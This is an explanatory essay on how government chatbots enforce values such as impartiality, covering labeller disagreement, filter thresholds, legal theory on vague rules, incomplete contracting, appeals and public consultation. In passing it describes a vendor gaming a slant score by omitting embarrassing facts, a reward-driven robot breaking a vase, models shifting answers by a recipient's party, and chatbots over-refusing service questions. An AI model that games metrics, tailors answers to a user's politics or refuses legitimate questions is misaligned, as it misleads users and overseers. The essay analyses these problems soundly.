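One reader will see a true sentence such as "The grant is now more generous than it has been for ten years" as a useful fact, and another will see it as a campaign slogan. Existing guidance may not help much. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, reviewed advice to officials on using chatbots, mainly in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The documents commonly included warnings against "bias" but did not always define it. Where they did, the term generally meant discrimination against particular groups or views.

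So the people who label the examples have to decide, and they often disagree. When Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained a forerunner of ChatGPT on human judgements, their labellers agreed on which reply was better roughly 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and colleagues, 2022) found that more conservative raters were less likely to mark anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to mark African American English as toxic. Neither experiment concerned a government chatbot, but both suggest that the choice of labellers partly determines what a filter will block.

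The usual way to settle a split is to take the majority's label. Suppose 40% of the public would call the sentence about the generous grant campaigning. A random panel of three people would then label it as campaigning with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

If two people in five object to a sentence, a randomly chosen panel of 101 people deciding by majority vote would label it unacceptable only about 2% of the time. The label is much more consistent than a smaller panel's, but only because it almost always records the sentence as simply acceptable, despite the 40% of people who object.

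The team could instead train the filter to predict the share of people who would object, which is 0.4 here. The threshold then determines how large a minority must be before its objection blocks a reply. At 0.5 users see the sentence, and at 0.3 they don't. If B is the harm done by blocking a reply that a reader would have accepted, and L is the harm done by showing one that the reader would object to, the threshold that minimises the expected harm is

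t = B / (B + L)

At a threshold of 0.5, blocking an acceptable reply and showing an objectionable one count as equally bad. At 0.9, blocking the acceptable reply counts as nine times as bad, and at 0.2, showing the objectionable one counts as four times as bad. An engineer who chooses a threshold also sets this ratio, even without having thought about it.

The people making these choices tend to have less authority at each successive step, even though the later steps determine what users see. Changes to the Civil Service Code are public, but an engineer could lower a threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 without anyone outside the team knowing. Governments also differ in which steps they set publicly. China's standard sets the 90% pass mark but lets companies label the answers, while the US Department of Energy's clause forbids systematic slant but sets no threshold.

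### Why a longer rulebook still has gaps

The team can remove only some of these choices by writing more detailed rules. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argues that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic can't settle the debatable cases, because it only shows what follows once someone has taken "the responsibility of deciding" what counts as a vehicle.

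Hart also describes a judge who tries to avoid this responsibility. The judge thinks of an ordinary car and defines a vehicle by three of its features: it normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. The judge then has to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles, regardless of the rule's purpose. A filter that has learned the surface features of campaign language can go wrong in the same way. It might block "the government has abolished the grant" because the sentence resembles an attack, but pass a flattering comparison written in a neutral tone.

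Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, thought Hart had conceded too little. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) gives the example of patriots who want to mount a wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises Fuller's conclusion as saying that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself. That seems too strong for chatbots, since no plausible purpose would make "vote for the governing party" an impartial reply about heating grants. But Fuller's truck is a useful warning about clear rules. A ban on naming political parties is easy to enforce, but it would stop the chatbot from telling a pupil which party is in government.

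Economists reached a similar view by studying contracts. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists several reasons for such gaps. People can't foresee every event, drafting takes effort, and some events are hard to describe in terms a court could verify. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court fill it when more is known. The paper argues that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that errors in specifying them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

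"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses as its main example a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it, knowing that courts and employers would treat breaking it as a breach, as would anyone with ordinary manners. Law and custom fill the gap in the worker's contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms, because nobody can write them all into the goal.

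Language models have eased this problem since 2018. They are trained on a great deal of text about vases, contracts and manners, so they can usually infer the unwritten term. This helps when nearly everyone would agree, but less in the paper's harder variations, where the boxes contain urgent medical supplies or the vase is sacred to the people waiting for them. A model can also predict what a typical civil servant would think of the sentence about the generous grant, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide when civil servants disagree.

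If schools pay teachers according to test results, teachers may neglect skills that tests measure badly, such as creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that a fixed salary can work better. A similar problem could arise if a department pays a vendor for a low slant score. Slanted phrases are easier to count than missing facts, so the vendor could improve its score by leaving out any fact that embarrasses one side. The department might therefore do better to measure slant and investigate bad results than to tie payment directly to the score.

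### Does enforcing a value decide what it means?

These problems suggest an argument against automatic enforcement of public values:

1. To enforce a value automatically, an operator needs a test that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.
2. Such a test needs a settled meaning for the value.
3. Many public values have no settled meaning.
4. So an operator who enforces such a value settles its meaning for everyone who uses the chatbot.

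An operator needs a way to test whether answers are impartial. Without one, it can still put "be impartial" in the system prompt, but it can't tell whether the instruction worked or block an answer that ignores it. Human reviewers can use their own judgement instead of a test, but they can't read every answer before the user does.

A test for a value such as impartiality may not need a settled definition of it. A park keeper can turn away cars without an exact definition of a vehicle, and a filter can block appeals for votes without an exact definition of impartiality. A filter trained on examples is never given a definition. It still scores every reply, including those the labellers disagreed about, and a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. The operator can avoid forcing a yes or a no on borderline replies by having the software send them to a person.

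People can also easily exaggerate how unsettled public values are. Most people who ask about the heating grant want to know about savings limits and deadlines, and answering those questions impartially involves nothing controversial. A question can also have a clear answer even when someone disputes it. The 2020 result is a clear case of "winning an election", even though the president denies it. If denial were enough to make a fact unsettled, any government could remove an inconvenient fact from its chatbot by disputing it. A question is really open when informed people accept the same facts and still disagree, as they might about whether the grant is generous.

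Enforcement settles the meaning of a value only in the borderline cases that software decides alone, and only until someone changes the test. That is still considerable power. If a service answered ten million questions a year and 2% of its replies were borderline, an engineer would decide 200,000 of them by setting the threshold. There is also a risk that staff will come to treat the score as the value itself, as China's list of risks encourages companies to do.

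### What courts have that a filter lacks

Deciding borderline cases can be legitimate. Judges apply words like "reasonable" every day, British authorities have to show "due regard" for equality, and civil servants can be impartial without a numerical threshold. Courts make such decisions acceptable largely by giving reasons, following precedent and allowing appeals, and a chatbot can provide each of these safeguards to some extent.

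A guardrail can give limited reasons for rejecting a draft. GOV.UK Chat's checker already records which rule a draft broke, so the software could tell the user in plain language, for example "this reply broke our rule on political rhetoric", and link to the rule. That would be more useful than a longer explanation written by a model, which would be less reliable because the model can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the result.

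An operator can create something like legal precedent by keeping a file of borderline replies, with an official's ruling on each, and retesting the system on the whole file before every change. But models can treat similar cases differently for irrelevant reasons. AlgorithmWatch asked models to advise a German politician on which policy position the evidence most strongly supported. In one example, changing the recipient from a prominent centre-left politician to a centre-right one reversed the answer, even though AlgorithmWatch had repeatedly asked for an evidence-based reply that acknowledged uncertainty. The tests were small, and similar changes often had no such effect. Still, a court would lose its authority if it changed its view of the evidence after learning a litigant's political party, so the file needs pairs of cases that differ only in details that shouldn't matter.

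Chatbots lack an appeals process more than anything else. DSIT offers none for GOV.UK Chat on the grounds that it makes no decisions. That is reasonable when an answer is slow or clumsy, but less reasonable when the chatbot refuses to answer, because the user has lost information and may not know why. A feedback button counts as an appeal only if somebody outside the team can read the complaint, overrule the filter and have the rule changed. An existing ombudsman could probably handle these appeals.

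Human services can also be hard to hold to account. A call-centre worker who declines to discuss a subject rarely gives written reasons, and few callers challenge the refusal. In one respect a chatbot is easier to hold to account, because a tester can put the same thousand borderline questions to it before and after every change, which would be impractical in a call centre. However, a badly chosen threshold in a chatbot affects every user at once, while one worker's odd idea of impartiality affects only that worker's callers.

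### Proposals for making the choices openly

The easiest reform is to publish the system prompt, each filter's rules and thresholds, and a dated log of changes. Disclosure on request has had discouraging results. AlgorithmWatch reports that the British government released seven questions that its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT, then rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". Germany's digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots as minister, although he had told a newspaper that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. Those requests concerned officials' own use of chatbots, but an agency could make equally fine distinctions when asked about a public one. Automatic publication would make that harder.

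An agency could publish its rule on political rhetoric, along with a few dozen borderline replies and how it ruled on them, while withholding examples that would help someone trick the system. Readers would learn more from those rulings than from the rule. Publishing a slanted rule would give opponents something definite to object to, though it wouldn't make the rule fair.

The best-known trials of asking the public what values a chatbot should follow come from companies, not governments. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The public's rules overlapped with the company's own by about half, and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on them showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's rules,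 and performed about as well on language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible replies to sensitive questions, and compared their preferences with its published rules for its models. The two mostly matched, and the company changed some of the passages where they didn't.

These trials show that ordinary people can help write usable rules at modest cost, but they are less helpful for hard cases. The 2023 project kept statements that had broad support across groups, so it tended to drop the questions that divided people, which most need a ruling. A popular rule can also mislead when a chatbot applies it to facts. One of the public's rules favoured information that "reflects all sides of a situation". That is sensible for heat pump subsidies, but it would give parents false balance about vaccines and autism. A government could reasonably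 ask the public how its chatbot should handle disagreements about values, and leave questions of fact to people who have examined the evidence.

The public could also help choose the sources. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) describes how Evanston, Illinois, let residents of a historically redlined neighbourhood examine and add to local health data before the city published it. In the Dorchester area of Boston, community groups have chosen the sources for a neighbourhood chatbot called On the Porch, which had not yet opened in October 2026. Gordon reports that the Evanston residents became willing to work with the city, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no measurements. Gordon argues that people trust a source when they believe it shares some of their values. That may be true, but a trusted source can still be wrong, so the operator would have to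 check the accuracy of a neighbourhood's chosen sources as carefully as its own.

Independent auditors can check whether a chatbot follows its published rules. New York's auditors found contradictory answers that the city's own accuracy figure did not reflect. To test impartiality, auditors would need the right to choose their own questions, see the change log and run swap tests without warning. Audits are better at catching departures from a rule than at judging the rule itself. If a department defined impartiality as "never contradict a minister", a perfect audit score would mean that the chatbot never corrected a minister who was wrong.

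A government can also limit its chatbot to services and the law, where the five sources of public values usually agree. This removes many arguments about history and ideology, but the boundary is not always clear. A mother who asks when her baby's vaccinations are due may well ask next whether they are safe. A veteran filling in a form may need to know whether the Department of War is the same body as the Department of Defense. A chatbot that refuses such questions is over-refusing. The operator should therefore base the limits on what people need in order to use a service, publish them, and apply them the same way whichever party a question might embarrass.

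The remaining option is to let software answer the clear questions and pass the contested ones to staff. The staff time needed depends almost entirely on how many questions are contested. If a service received ten million questions a year, passed on 1% of them and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time staff. At 10%, it would take a hundred staff. They could record each ruling in the precedent file so that the software could answer similar questions later. They would also need protection from pressure, because the government would want the same answers from them as from the software. A CDC official who took over the mother's question about autism would work from the same rewritten page, and might have to choose between repeating it and telling her what the studies found.
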